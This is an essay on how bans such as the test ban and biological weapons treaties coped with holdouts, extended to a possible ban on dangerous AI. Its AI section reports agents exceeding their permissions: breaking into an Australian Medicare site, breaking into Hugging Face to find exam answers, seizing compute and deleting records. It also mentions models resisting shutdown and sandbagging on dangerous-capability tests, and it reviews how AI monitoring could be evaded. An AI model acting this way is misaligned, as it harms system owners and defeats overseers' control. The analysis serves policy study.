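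In 2012 the defence minister, Anatoly Serdyukov, told Putin on camera that his ministry was planning weapons based on new principles, including "genetic" ones. After protests in Russia and abroad, the government deleted the remark from the public transcript, according to Zilinskas and Mauger (2018). It is hard to imagine a genetic weapon that the BWC would permit, but Serdyukov was reading from a list that also included beam and "psychophysical" weapons, so he may have been repeating a slogan rather than describing a project.

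The US State Department used to write in its annual compliance reports that it could not tell whether Russia had ended the Soviet programme. Since 2021 it has stated that Russia maintains an offensive biological weapons programme in violation of the Biological Weapons Convention. The public versions of the reports give little evidence for the new assessment. Russia denies the charge and accuses the United States of running military biological laboratories near Russia's borders.

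The three main military laboratories, in Kirov, Sergiev Posad and Yekaterinburg, remain closed to foreigners. The anthrax that escaped in 1979 came from the Yekaterinburg laboratory. Leitenberg and Zilinskas warn in their history, quoted in Theriot's review, that the Ministry of Defence retains a "residual ability" to continue the old programme. They add that, because no outsider knows what has happened inside those laboratories since 1992, "perhaps the situation is better than might be feared".

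## States that refused to join

France and China never signed the PTBT, and both tested nuclear weapons in the atmosphere for years after 1963. They were holdouts, states that refuse to join a ban and openly continue the activity or keep the option to do so. Holdouts break no promise, unlike violators such as the Soviet Union, which ran a secret biological weapons programme while it was a party to the BWC.

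Other governments can respond to a holdout because they know what it is doing, whereas they did not know what the Soviet biological weapons programme was doing. In 1963 Washington expected China to test nuclear weapons and negotiated the PTBT's withdrawal clause with that in mind. But unlike a violator, a holdout cannot be accused of breaking the treaty, so those it harms have to find some other rule that it has broken.

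### Why France and China refused

When the PTBT opened for signature, its three original parties had hydrogen bombs, but France and China did not. President Charles de Gaulle told reporters in July 1963 that the agreement took no weapons away from the superpowers and that France would go on building its own. The Chinese government called the treaty a fraud meant to preserve a nuclear monopoly and instead proposed a world conference on destroying all nuclear weapons.

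To persuade France to join, Kennedy offered technical help that might have made atmospheric tests unnecessary. De Gaulle refused because he wanted a bomb developed independently of the United States. The French still distrusted American protection in 1973, and McWhinney (2024) links their defence of the tests that year to a fear that better relations between the superpowers would lead the United States to withdraw its nuclear forces from Europe.

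The complaint about a freeze had some merit, since the treaty took effect just after the superpowers had finished their largest test series. But the complaint was against the superpowers, while the fallout came down on Polynesians, Fijians and Australians, who had no nuclear weapons. A treaty's unfairness may be a good reason not to sign it, but it does not justify exposing third parties to radiation.

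### What their tests added to the fallout

After the 1963 treaty, France tested nuclear weapons in the atmosphere from 1966 to 1974 and China from 1964 to 1980. Atomic Archive's *Total Nuclear Testing Yields* lists 50 French atmospheric tests totaling 10.0 megatons and 23 Chinese tests totaling 21.9. Johnston's Archive's *Chronological Listing of Above Ground Nuclear Detonations* lists 46 French tests totaling 11.4 megatons and 23 Chinese tests totaling 21.5. Both French totals include four small tests from before the treaty. The difference in the French counts probably comes from safety trials, which check that a bomb will not go off by accident. By either count, the two countries exploded about 32 megatons in the atmosphere after 1963, two-thirds of it Chinese.

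That was about 7% of the 440 megatons that all countries exploded in the atmosphere, a total from *Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation*, an annex to UNSCEAR's 2000 report. Their share of the fallout was larger, because the biggest Soviet bombs got most of their energy from fusion, which leaves less radioactive debris. The annex estimates that debris from 161 megatons of fission spread around the world. Its yearly figures for 1964 to 1980 add up to about 18 megatons, or 11%.

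Strontium-90 fallout in the northern hemisphere dropped by 94% between 1963 and 1967, according to the same annex. It then levelled off for several years, while China was testing hydrogen bombs. The southern hemisphere had always received less, but its fallout declined more slowly, partly because France was testing there. In 1971 the north received 7% of its peak amount and the south 36% of its own.

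These averages do not show what happened near the test sites. In July 1974 the cloud from one of the last French atmospheric tests drifted over Tahiti, where most of French Polynesia's people lived.

### Australia and New Zealand go to court

On 9 May 1973 Australia and New Zealand each brought a case against France at the International Court of Justice in The Hague. France had never signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, so they relied on general international law, which binds states whether or not they sign a treaty.

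Australia claimed that every state had a right to be free from atmospheric testing by anyone. It also claimed that France had violated Australian sovereignty by depositing fallout on Australian territory without consent, and had infringed the freedom of the seas by closing and polluting parts of the Pacific. The sovereignty argument did not require Australia to prove that anyone would fall ill, because the government held that it alone could decide whether Australians should be exposed to more radiation. If the judges had accepted this, France could not have defended itself by arguing that the dose was small.

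New Zealand asked the judges for a broader declaration that any French nuclear test in the region that produced fallout violated New Zealand's rights, according to *Nuclear Tests Case (New Zealand v. France)*, the International Court of Justice's summary of both judgments. This would have covered underground tests that leaked.

France replied that the court manifestly had no jurisdiction, asked it to drop the case and sent no lawyers. It said the fallout reaching Australia was negligible and no danger to health. On 22 June 1973 the judges ordered France, by eight votes to six, to avoid tests that deposited fallout on Australia or New Zealand while the cases were pending. France began a new series of tests the next month and another in June 1974. Between the two series, it withdrew its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction. Australia called the tests "a clear and deliberate breach"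 of the order, but the court had no means of enforcing it.

### A promise that became binding

The International Court of Justice's *Nuclear Tests Case (Australia v. France)* (1974) traces how the French position changed. On 8 June 1974 the French president's office announced that France would be able to move to underground testing once that summer's tests were over. Two days later the French embassy in Wellington told New Zealand that these would be the last atmospheric tests "in the normal course of events". President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing dropped that qualification on 25 July, when he said he had made it clear that this round would be the last.

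Lionel Murphy, Australia's Attorney-General, objected in the Australian Senate in September that preparing to test underground was different from promising never to test in the atmosphere again, and that France had kept the right to test there. On 11 October the French defence minister said twice that there would be no atmospheric tests in 1975, and agreed that he had not added the qualifier "in the normal course of events".

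On 20 December the court ruled, by nine votes to six, that France had bound itself. A state that publicly declares what it will do, and intends to be bound, takes on a legal obligation, even if it gets nothing in return and no other state accepts the offer. The court held that Australia and New Zealand had wanted an end to the tests and now had one, so there was no longer a dispute and it did not have to decide whether the tests had been legal or whether it had jurisdiction. Four of the dissenting judges objected that Australia had also asked for a declaration that the tests were unlawful, which France's promise to stop did not give it.

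*Word Made Law*, a law-journal comment on the judgments, suggests that if the judges had faced the question, the testing states might well have ignored a ruling against them. A majority might also have found that the PTBT created no rights against states outside it, or that nobody could show a definite injury caused by French tests alone. Either finding would have given France and China a judgment in their favour. By avoiding the question, the court obtained an obligation from France but left the law on fallout unsettled.

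France's obligation also covered only atmospheric tests. When France resumed underground tests in the Pacific in 1995, New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice to reopen its case, but the judges refused because the 1974 judgment did not concern underground tests.

### Why France stopped in 1974 and China in 1980

In September 1974 the French foreign minister told the UN General Assembly that French nuclear technology had reached a stage at which the programme could continue underground. But France had already tested underground before it moved to testing in the atmosphere. The Nuclear Weapons Databook Project lists 13 underground French tests in Algeria between 1961 and 1966. France had to leave Algeria, which had become independent in 1962, and it wanted to test hydrogen bombs that were too large for the Algerian site. Returning to underground testing meant drilling deep shafts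 into a Pacific atoll, which was a new technical problem.

The test sizes suggest that the need for large explosions in the open was ending. The next table gives averages calculated from Atomic Archive's totals.

| State | Atmospheric tests | Average yield | Underground tests | Average yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 50 | 200 kilotons | 160 | 25 kilotons |
| China | 23 | 950 kilotons | 22 | 70 kilotons |

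France exploded its first hydrogen bomb, a 2.6-megaton device, in 1968. By the mid-1970s its designers were working mainly on smaller missile warheads, which they could test underground.

Technical progress made it possible for France to stop testing in the atmosphere, but underground testing cost more, and without complaints the government would have had little reason to pay for it. By 1973 there were many complaints. Australian trade unions refused to handle French ships and aircraft, Peru broke off diplomatic relations, and New Zealand sent a frigate towards the test zone with a cabinet minister aboard. French officials were already considering the move underground that year, before Giscard took office. The protests probably brought it forward, though no one can say by how much. The court cases may have had a smaller effect by leading French ministers to state their promise more plainly,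 since they knew that Australia was studying their statements closely.

Protest had less influence on China's decision to stop testing in the atmosphere. China had not accepted the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, so no other country could sue it there, and its own citizens could not campaign against the tests. Fallout from a Chinese test in 1976 turned up in milk in the eastern United States, but the US government wanted China as a counterweight to the Soviet Union and complained little. China carried out its first underground test in 1969 but needed another decade to master the method. It tested its largest bomb, of about 4 megatons, in November 1976 and held its last atmospheric test in October 1980. The government did not promise to stop atmospheric testing until 1986, when it no longer had to give anything up to do so.

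### States outside the BWC

France and China also stayed out of the Biological Weapons Convention at first, and both joined in 1984. France objected in 1972 that nobody could verify compliance, but that year it passed a law banning biological weapons on its own territory. The US State Department believes that China had an offensive programme before it joined. Two states outside the treaty may therefore have behaved in opposite ways, and other countries could not easily have told the difference.

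Four of the eight states still outside the Biological Weapons Convention have signed but not ratified it, and international law obliges them not to defeat its purpose in the meantime. Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea, Haiti and Somalia have given little cause for suspicion, and their governments may have had more urgent things to do. Outsiders have long suspected Egypt, Israel and Syria of keeping at least the option of biological weapons, but none has announced that it has any. After joining the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, Syria declared a plant for making ricin, a toxin that both conventions cover.

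A state outside the BWC differs less from a secret violator than France, which stayed out of the Partial Test Ban Treaty, differed from the Soviet Union, which joined it. France could not have hidden its tests over Mururoa. A state that refuses to join the BWC reveals only that it has made no promise, and members cannot prove that they have kept theirs. The Soviet Union ran a secret biological programme as a member, and so did South Africa, which joined in 1975, during the 1980s.

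### Can a ban succeed without the holdouts?

The PTBT is good evidence that a ban can succeed without every state if the largest actors join. Over seventeen years, French and Chinese tests put as much long-range fallout into the air as all the testing powers together produced in about two and a half years at the average pace of 1952 to 1958, or in less than five months at the pace of 1961 and 1962. This fits the testing game, in which even a partial ban is worthwhile.

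The holdouts were also far behind in nuclear weapons, which helped the treaty. When China exploded its first bomb in October 1964, no party used the withdrawal clause. The United States had carried out hundreds of tests and could continue underground, so it had little to fear from 23 Chinese tests. If the Soviet Union had been the holdout, the Senate would never have approved the treaty. A ban can work despite holdouts if they are too weak to threaten its members and too small to do much of the harm.

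Neither condition helps much with contagious weapons. Fallout adds up, so most of the harm comes from whoever tests most, but an epidemic can begin in a small laboratory. If seven states with large programmes gave up smallpox and an eighth kept it in one badly run laboratory, the virus could still escape. Most biological weapons are not contagious, and for those the size of a programme matters more.

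### The cost of stopping

A ban can reduce fallout even while some states refuse to join. Most of the reduction came before either France or China stopped testing in the atmosphere. Ending atmospheric testing altogether may require that holdouts can later stop without giving up much. The evidence fits this claim, since both countries stopped once they had developed hydrogen bombs and could test underground. North Korea, which never signed the PTBT, has carried out all six of its nuclear tests underground. In 2017 its foreign minister suggested that it might explode a hydrogen bomb over the Pacific, but it never did.

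Giving up underground tests as well was a greater sacrifice, and France and China did so only after more testing. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* dates France's last test to January 1996 and China's to July, and both countries signed the CTBT that September. France's final series of six tests was partly meant to collect data for computer simulations that would replace testing.

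Joining a ban may also have disadvantages unrelated to the banned weapon. Egypt has linked its ratification of the BWC to Israel's refusal to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Egypt would lose bargaining leverage by ratifying, even if it had no use for biological weapons.

A ban that lets holdouts finish testing before they stop rewards them for holding out. France and China developed hydrogen bombs before they stopped testing in the atmosphere. They faced few penalties and kept the advantage they had gained by exposing other countries to fallout. Kennedy had hoped a test ban would hinder China, but it did not. Other states could reasonably conclude that they should catch up before joining.

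The wait for France and China to stop testing in the atmosphere was tolerable because each test did limited harm. If each of their 69 atmospheric tests after 1963 had carried a 1% chance of a worldwide disaster, the chance of reaching the end of 1980 without one would have been 50%.

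## Whether dangerous AI development meets the conditions that made the bans possible

People who fear losing control of advanced AI think its developers are risking a worldwide disaster. Whether governments would want a ban depends partly on how visible the harm is and how much they would give up. The PTBT addressed radioactive fallout, which had been measured, and left its parties a good substitute in underground testing. The BWC banned weapons that the United States hardly valued.

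### The feared loss of control

Engineers train a modern AI system on huge amounts of data and reward it for doing well on tasks, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line, and they find out afterwards what it has learned to do. Increasingly they build agents, AI systems that plan and act towards a goal with little supervision, using tools such as a web browser. The fear is that an agent will learn a goal its makers did not intend, or pursue the intended goal by means they would have forbidden, and be too capable for them to correct or switch off.

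An AI agent could resist being switched off without being hostile. Geoffrey Hinton, a leading AI scientist who left Google in 2023 to speak about the risks, argues that power is a useful step towards almost any goal, because a system with more of it can complete its tasks more easily. McNamara (2024) summarises this argument in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence* and calls this the most ominous of the risks he describes. There is small-scale laboratory evidence of such resistance. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), written by forty scientists, notes that some AI systems have violated their safety instructions in tests to avoid being shut down. It concludes that nobody has a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems.

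A nuclear test added a known amount of strontium-90 to the world, and a chemist in St. Louis or Moscow could measure it in milk. The risk of losing control of AI has no comparable measure. The closest is a measure of ability. One study that the panel cites found that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. But a system that can complete longer tasks is not necessarily more harmful, and nobody knows at what task length, if any, it would become uncontrollable.

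Measurements of AI's dangers are also less trustworthy than measurements of fallout. AI models can sometimes recognise a test, and the panel warns that a model might then deliberately do badly on a test for dangerous abilities. Measuring strontium-90 did not pose this problem. Anyone could also buy milk to test for strontium-90, whereas government experts mostly see the safety data that AI developers choose to share.

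### Agents that broke into other people's systems

In 2026 AI agents began to cause harm that crossed borders and had a known source. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get unpublished data from an Australian health institute, it turned to a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It found a way to run commands on the server without a password and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which is based on documents the Australian government tabled in parliament, reports that the agent was an internal one without the usual safeguards.

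OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, but the company did not tell Australia until 10 September, when it emailed an address meant for tips from the public. Staff opened the message almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information.

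A parliamentary inquiry questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, opened with an apology, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). He said the company had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first, but now thought it better to report partial information. By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, and it had notified more than 100 organisations around the world of similar incidents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The government is considering a law that would make such reports compulsory, and Kwon said OpenAI would welcome one.

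In the best-known case, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity exam broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers. They had access to its systems for about two and a half days, from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity on its own side until 19 July. The Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* lists other cases and quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, as saying that the agents also took over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. Between July and September, OpenAI's rival Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which it had mistakenly connected models to the internet during tests. In one, a model mistook a real business for its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. In another, a model uploaded a malicious software package that real computers then installed.

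The Medicare breach had a victim, a date and a responsible party in another country, the same features that made the *Lucky Dragon* a scandal in 1954. But Japanese chemists could analyse the ash from the boat without American help, and parents could contribute to the Baby Tooth Survey just by posting a tooth. Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not reported it. OpenAI was spending over $500,000 a day and using about 7,000 specialised chips to search its own records for more cases.

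Disclosure has become faster. OpenAI now monitors its models during training and alerted the state of New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Anthropic told the inquiry that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no Australian cases. Outsiders cannot easily check either company's search.

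### From small harms to a large one

The incidents are good evidence for part of the fear, because agents pursued the goals people had given them by means nobody had authorised, and in the Medicare case the developer took almost two months to notice. The incidents are much weaker evidence that an AI system could take power from people and keep it. The agents were trying to finish their tasks, the data from the Medicare site were statistics, and OpenAI and Hugging Face regained control. Several cases also depended on a misconfigured test or missing safeguards, which engineers can fix.

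Researchers estimated deaths from fallout by assuming that risk rises in a straight line with dose. Nobody can estimate the risk from AI this way, because a hundred small break-ins do not add up to one catastrophe. The incidents are closer to near misses, which are evidence of danger only to the extent that they are more likely in a dangerous world than in a safe one. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that advanced AI will be very hard to control and that engineers will learn to control it. If a year like 2026 had a 90% chance of happening under the first view and a 60% chance under the second, the incidents should raise the observer's confidence in the first view from 50% to 60%, which is a real change but not enough to settle an argument between governments.

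Incident counts have a similar weakness. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research group, recorded 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the thirty days to 7 August, above an earlier peak of 10.5 in March. More people were using agents by then, and more were looking for incidents, so the rise is weak evidence that each agent had become more dangerous.

In the 1950s, measured harm from nuclear tests changed politics by making the risk concrete, even though it did not prove a catastrophe. Only about a fifth of Americans had wanted to stop testing hydrogen bombs in 1954. An August 2026 survey, taken before the Medicare breach became public, found that 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity.

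### Scientific panels

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025, seventy years after it created UNSCEAR, its committee on radiation. The panel's members come from every region and include people from the United States, China, Russia and Iran. One of its two chairs is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI. SpaceDaily describes the panel as an attempt to do for AI what the UN's climate panel does for global warming. The AI panel issued its preliminary report in July 2026, and the United Nations (2026) expects its first comprehensive report in 2027.

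UNSCEAR had an easier job, because it could give both Cold War blocs the same dose figures. The AI panel depends heavily on what a few companies disclose. It describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence before they act but may get it too late. UNSCEAR could also study the effects of weapons tests, whereas the resolution that set up the AI panel confines it to the non-military domain. The panel therefore cannot assess military uses, which governments may be least willing to give up.

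António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said at the launch of the report that "we can no longer say we did not know", according to UN News (2026). His statement goes further than the panel did on loss of control. The panel found that safeguards are inadequate and that the gap between capabilities and safeguards may lead to catastrophe, but it gave no estimate of how likely one is. UNSCEAR's first report did not settle how many people fallout would kill either, but the testing powers signed the PTBT five years later.

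### How far apart the experts are

An earlier expert panel, set up after the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England, could not agree on how likely people are to lose control of AI. Computer Weekly reported that its members disagreed even about what AI systems could already do. Hinton and Bengio think that AI systems far more capable than people may come fairly soon and may escape human control. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with them, thinks that today's language models will not lead to such systems. Other critics, whom McNamara cites, see little hard evidence that AI threatens humanity's existence and worry more about failures in infrastructure that relies on it.

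Some of the most alarming estimates come from inside AI companies. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September that he puts the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for giving human goals to a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human. He has no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate the danger of his employer's product, though such warnings can also make the product sound powerful.

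Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement, with no inputs for a critic to dispute. Sakharov calculated his estimate of the harm from fallout, so a critic could replace his population or his risk per dose and get a new answer. But even if Hubinger's figure is a hundred times too high and the chance is 0.1%, the average toll is still about 8 million people, twice AFP's estimate of all the deaths that atmospheric testing will cause. Governments seldom act on such averages, though, and people could already detect the fallout that alarmed the public before 1963.

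### What abstaining would cost

Atmospheric testing had a few powerful supporters in the armed forces and the weapons laboratories, and AI has such supporters and a large industry as well. According to the United Nations report, the leading AI companies' combined revenue grew from about $2 billion a year in 2023 to more than $70 billion by spring 2026, including $47 billion at Anthropic and $25 billion at OpenAI. Five American technology companies were on course to invest about $770 billion in 2026, mostly in data centres, up from about $150 billion in 2023. At that rate, they spend as much in a day and a half as the United States spent over thirty years on staying ready to resume atmospheric testing, ignoring inflation. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week.

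These figures overstate the cost of a narrow ban. If governments prohibited only systems that nobody could control, companies could go on selling the models they already have. But investors are presumably paying for future systems too, and some of that spending makes sense only if the systems keep improving.

Economists disagree about what the improvement is worth. The lowest estimates the panel cites put AI's contribution to productivity at under 1% over ten years. Others expect national income to be 5% to 7% higher. In a scenario where AI can do nearly all work, output rises about tenfold while wages fall sharply. This disagreement complicates a ban. People who doubt that AI will become very powerful see little to lose by banning superintelligence, but also little reason to do so. Those who expect it to become very powerful see both the danger and the large gains that a ban would give up.

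Armed forces are also interested in AI. In early 2024 McNamara reported that the US Department of Defense was calling AI a leap-ahead technology, and that American strategists saw leadership in AI as a way to extend military dominance. President Putin has predicted that the power that leads in AI will dominate the world, and has compared Russia's AI industry to the Soviet nuclear programme. Cybersecurity is a more recent reason for that interest. In 2026 an AI model found a flaw that people had missed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. On a set of 1,507 tasks that require an agent to reproduce known software flaws, the best success rate rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year. An armed force could use such a system to defend its computers or attack an enemy's.

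Nuclear bombs also reached a size at which they could destroy any likely target, and a larger one was then mostly a burden to carry. The Soviet Union never made its 50-megaton bomb a standard weapon. By contrast, there is no obvious point at which a more capable AI system stops being useful to a company or an army.

### Possible substitutes

States could accept the PTBT because their weapons designers could keep testing underground. The closest equivalent for AI would be contained training, in which developers build and test dangerous systems on computers sealed off from the outside world.

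The incidents of 2026 are evidence against the idea that dangerous AI development can be contained as underground nuclear tests were. The agents that entered Hugging Face escaped a test that was supposed to contain them. Anthropic's cases are weaker evidence, since its tests were mistakenly connected to the internet, and the Medicare agent seems to have had web access as part of its task. Developers can correct such mistakes, as American engineers did after the Baneberry leak, and the PTBT survived decades of small leaks. But an AI system that escaped and copied itself elsewhere might pose the full danger that containment was meant to prevent. It is also harder to contain a system that is trying to get out than to seal a shaft against gas.

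Containing an AI system also removes most of its benefit. A weapons laboratory could collect the data it needed from an underground test while the debris stayed underground, but in AI the trained system is both the product and the possible danger. A company earns little from a system it is not allowed to connect to customers. Scientists could question a sealed system and use its answers, but they would have to judge whether a machine more capable than they are was misleading them.

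If much of what people hope to get from superintelligence is better medicine and science, narrow AI systems, which do one kind of task, could supply a good part of it. AlphaFold has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, and over 3 million researchers use the results. In India, an AI system has helped screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease that causes blindness. The UN panel finds that narrow systems are easier to govern in high-stakes fields than general-purpose ones, partly because existing rules for medical devices fit them.

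Narrow AI systems would not supply everything that general-purpose models do. Most of the revenue comes from general-purpose models, which write, program and answer questions about anything, and a company cannot replace one with a thousand separate tools at the same price. A narrow system can also be dangerous if it is built to design pathogens. Underground testing was a closer substitute for the tests that the Partial Test Ban Treaty prohibited, because it gave the same laboratories nearly the same knowledge for the same purpose, while narrow AI would provide different benefits, partly to different companies.

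States could also keep using the general models that already exist. The panel points out that electricity reached factories decades before it clearly raised productivity, because owners first had to redesign the factories. If AI is similar, companies have years of gains ahead even if the models never improve. A halt would then cost the economy less than one might expect from the investment figures, but this would not reassure a government that expected a rival to keep improving its models.

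### The argument that no state gains

Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, argues that no state gains from a superintelligence it cannot control. If he is right, abstaining costs nothing, however much money is at stake. The argument needs four premises:

1. A superintelligence that nobody controls would act on its own goals, and the state that built it could not direct it against an enemy.
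2. Nobody knows how to build one that stays under control, or will know by the time somebody can build one at all.
3. The damage would reach the builder as surely as everyone else.
4. Owning a second uncontrolled system is no defence against the first.

It is therefore in each state's interest to stay out of dangerous AI development, and to have every other state stay out too. A ban would then require governments to do only what already suits them.

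Nixon's officials reasoned similarly in 1969 when they judged germs too unreliable to be worth keeping. But they could give up biological weapons alone because the United States could still respond to a Soviet germ attack with nuclear weapons. No state has a way to counter a runaway superintelligence built by someone else, so on Miotti's premises a state that abstained alone would give up nothing of value, but the danger would remain. Nixon's officials could also draw on more than two decades of American work on biological weapons. Nobody has tested a superintelligence, and even with germs, the Soviet leadership looked at much the same facts and chose to expand its program.

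The main objection is that each developer expects its own system to be safe. Hardly anyone plans to build a machine they are sure they cannot control, so the argument depends almost entirely on the second premise. Suppose that the first state to build a controlled superintelligence gains 50 and its rival loses 20, and that everyone loses 100 if the superintelligence is uncontrolled. The table gives each state's average result, using invented numbers and assuming that two equal rivals in a race are equally likely to finish first.

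| Chance of losing control | One state builds without a rival | Two equal rivals race | Nobody builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35 | 4 | 0 |
| 20% | 20 | −8 | 0 |
| 40% | −10 | −31 | 0 |
| 100% | −100 | −100 | 0 |

Miotti's case is the bottom row, where building is pointless in every circumstance, but a ban does not require a condition that strong. In this example, two equal rivals do better by halting than by racing once the chance of losing control passes about 13%, while a lone builder would accept a chance of up to 33%. At 20%, a state with no rival would therefore build, but two equal rivals would both be better off if neither did.

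Each state's confidence in itself removes much of its reason to support a ban. If each believes that its own system has a 5% chance of escaping control and its rival's has 30%, and that it will probably win the race, each will prefer the race to a halt. They cannot both be likely to win, and both may be wrong about the 5%. If the other will go ahead anyway, each also prefers to be the one that builds the system, unless loss of control is certain.

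The first premise also applies only to the last step, building an uncontrollable system. Before that, companies will build a series of increasingly capable systems that they can still control, and each will be useful and profitable. If nobody can tell in advance which step will lead to loss of control, each one looks like a reasonable gamble, as in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments with an unknown limit. A state can therefore accept all four of Miotti's premises and still move closer to building an uncontrollable system.

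### What kind of recklessness this is

Of the three sources of recklessness, the expectation that somebody else will go ahead anyway best fits the developers who speak most openly about danger. Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, says the company lacks a plan for superintelligence. The Hindustan Times notes that AI companies have repeatedly called for slower development while continuing to compete. If those calls are sincere, a halt that everyone can check should satisfy the companies.

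Developers who say that somebody will build superintelligence anyway often also estimate the risk as low. They usually add, at least to themselves, that it had better be them because they will be more careful. That is a judgment about risk, and people who have staked a career or a fortune on a project tend to underestimate its risks. Developers who think the danger is negligible, as LeCun's view would allow, need evidence of the danger rather than assurance about their rivals, and the incidents of 2026 provide only a little.

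Indifference is harder to find in what people say, but limited liability creates some of it. Shareholders' gains have no fixed limit, but they can lose no more than they invested, even if their company causes a disaster that costs the world a hundred times the company's value. Liability laws could partly correct this for accidents like the Medicare breach, but not for a catastrophe that left no courts in which to sue.

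The governments that joined the PTBT owned the bombs they stopped testing. In 2025, private companies produced 91% of the notable AI models that Stanford University's researchers counted. McNamara adds that the experts who might advise governments on AI are closer to commercial interests than the nuclear scientists were, because those scientists worked on state programmes. A company is in one way easier to stop than a state, because its government can forbid the work, as each party to the BWC must forbid its citizens to make germ weapons. But that government may also want the company to win.

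Few governments would have to agree to a ban at first. In 2025, American institutions produced 59 notable AI models, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. About 90% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters was in the United States and China. In September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway called for a legal bar on releasing AI systems that fail safety and control tests. Their countries would share the danger but have little of the dangerous activity to give up, like most of the countries that received fallout in the 1950s.

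## Whether a ban on dangerous AI development could be checked and enforced

If governments agreed to ban dangerous AI development, each would want to know that the others were complying. Developing a leading AI system leaves more traces than growing germs, but fewer than exploding a bomb in the air. It takes thousands of specialised chips, in buildings that satellites can photograph. However, nobody outside those buildings can tell whether the chips are training a forbidden system or answering customers' questions.

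### What monitors could watch

Chips are the easiest part of AI development to trace. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Unlike bacteria, chips do not multiply, so every hidden chip has to come from a factory. There are few enough of these factories for inspectors to count the chips that leave them.

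Large data centres, which house the chips, are also hard to hide. The biggest use about a gigawatt of electricity, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Small ones are easier to hide. Sixteen H100s, the Nvidia chips that researchers often use as a unit of computing power, need around 20 kilowatts with their cooling, about as much as eight to ten electric kettles.

The training run, the long calculation that turns data into a working model, is the hardest thing to see. Engineers measure its size in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Most proposals for a ban rely on a compute threshold, the amount of training FLOP above which a rule applies. Checking whether a training run has crossed the threshold requires records from inside the data centre.

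| Activity | What reveals it | How a state could hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test in the open air | Satellites, sound and debris, from thousands of kilometres away | Hardly at all |
| Gigawatt data centre | Satellite pictures, power supply | By lying about its purpose |
| Chip stocks | Factory, sales and customs records | By smuggling, or by under-reporting old stock |
| Training run | Records and devices inside the data centre | By splitting it up or passing it off as permitted work |
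| Germ weapons laboratory | Staff who talk, sometimes samples | By calling it vaccine research |

Mauricio Baker made an early comparison with arms control in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), which reviewed how states had checked three types of nuclear agreement. He concluded that, with preparation, states could reduce the difficulty of checking an AI treaty to a level they had managed in nuclear arms control. They would need affordable ways to check chips without exposing the work done on them. They would also need a partial checking system already running, so that they could close its gaps quickly once leaders wanted a deal.

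Akash Wasil and colleagues, in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), listed ten methods and sorted them by how much help they need from the suspected state. Satellites, customs data, electricity use, financial records and whistleblowers need little or none. Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI companies need the host's consent. Chips that report their own location or use need rules on how manufacturers build them. The researchers also described ways to evade each method, so the list is a guide to what might work, and most of the methods have never been tested against a state that was trying to cheat.

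### When the evidence carries secrets with it

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an article on the security website War on the Rocks, uses as a test case a modest agreement in which the United States and China keep competing but promise to declare every training run above a certain size, so that neither surprises the other. To check compliance, a monitor would want to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what data flows between them. But the same facts show how fast a country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work.

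Daley argues that in AI, each attempt to ease the familiar trade-off between transparency and security can make it worse. A government that fears spying hands over less data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement at home use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which bring more intrusion and more fear of spying. Better analysis doesn't end this cycle, because software that can detect a hidden training run can also work out a laboratory's schedule from harmless-looking reports, and may extract even more from stored reports years later.

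Daley wants monitoring channels that separate evidence of compliance from all other information and let the host check what information they collect, keep and pass on. The sensor that Soviet and American inspectors used at missile plants after 1987 did something like this for one kind of missile. For AI, engineers hope to build chips that can prove cryptographically how much computation they have done without revealing its purpose. Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced leaks of other information in six narrow verification tasks, but he calls it conjecture that the approach would hold up against a hostile government.

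His argument is not based on measurements, and the circle can be broken. Soviet leaders came to see inspections as less dangerous in the 1980s partly because they wanted an agreement. But the precedent closest to AI is the failed BWC protocol of 2001, which also involved both company and military secrets. Joint trials might help. For the CTBT, an international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods, many of which negotiators later adopted. Daley thinks AI would need similar trials on a much shorter schedule.

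### A treaty somebody has written out

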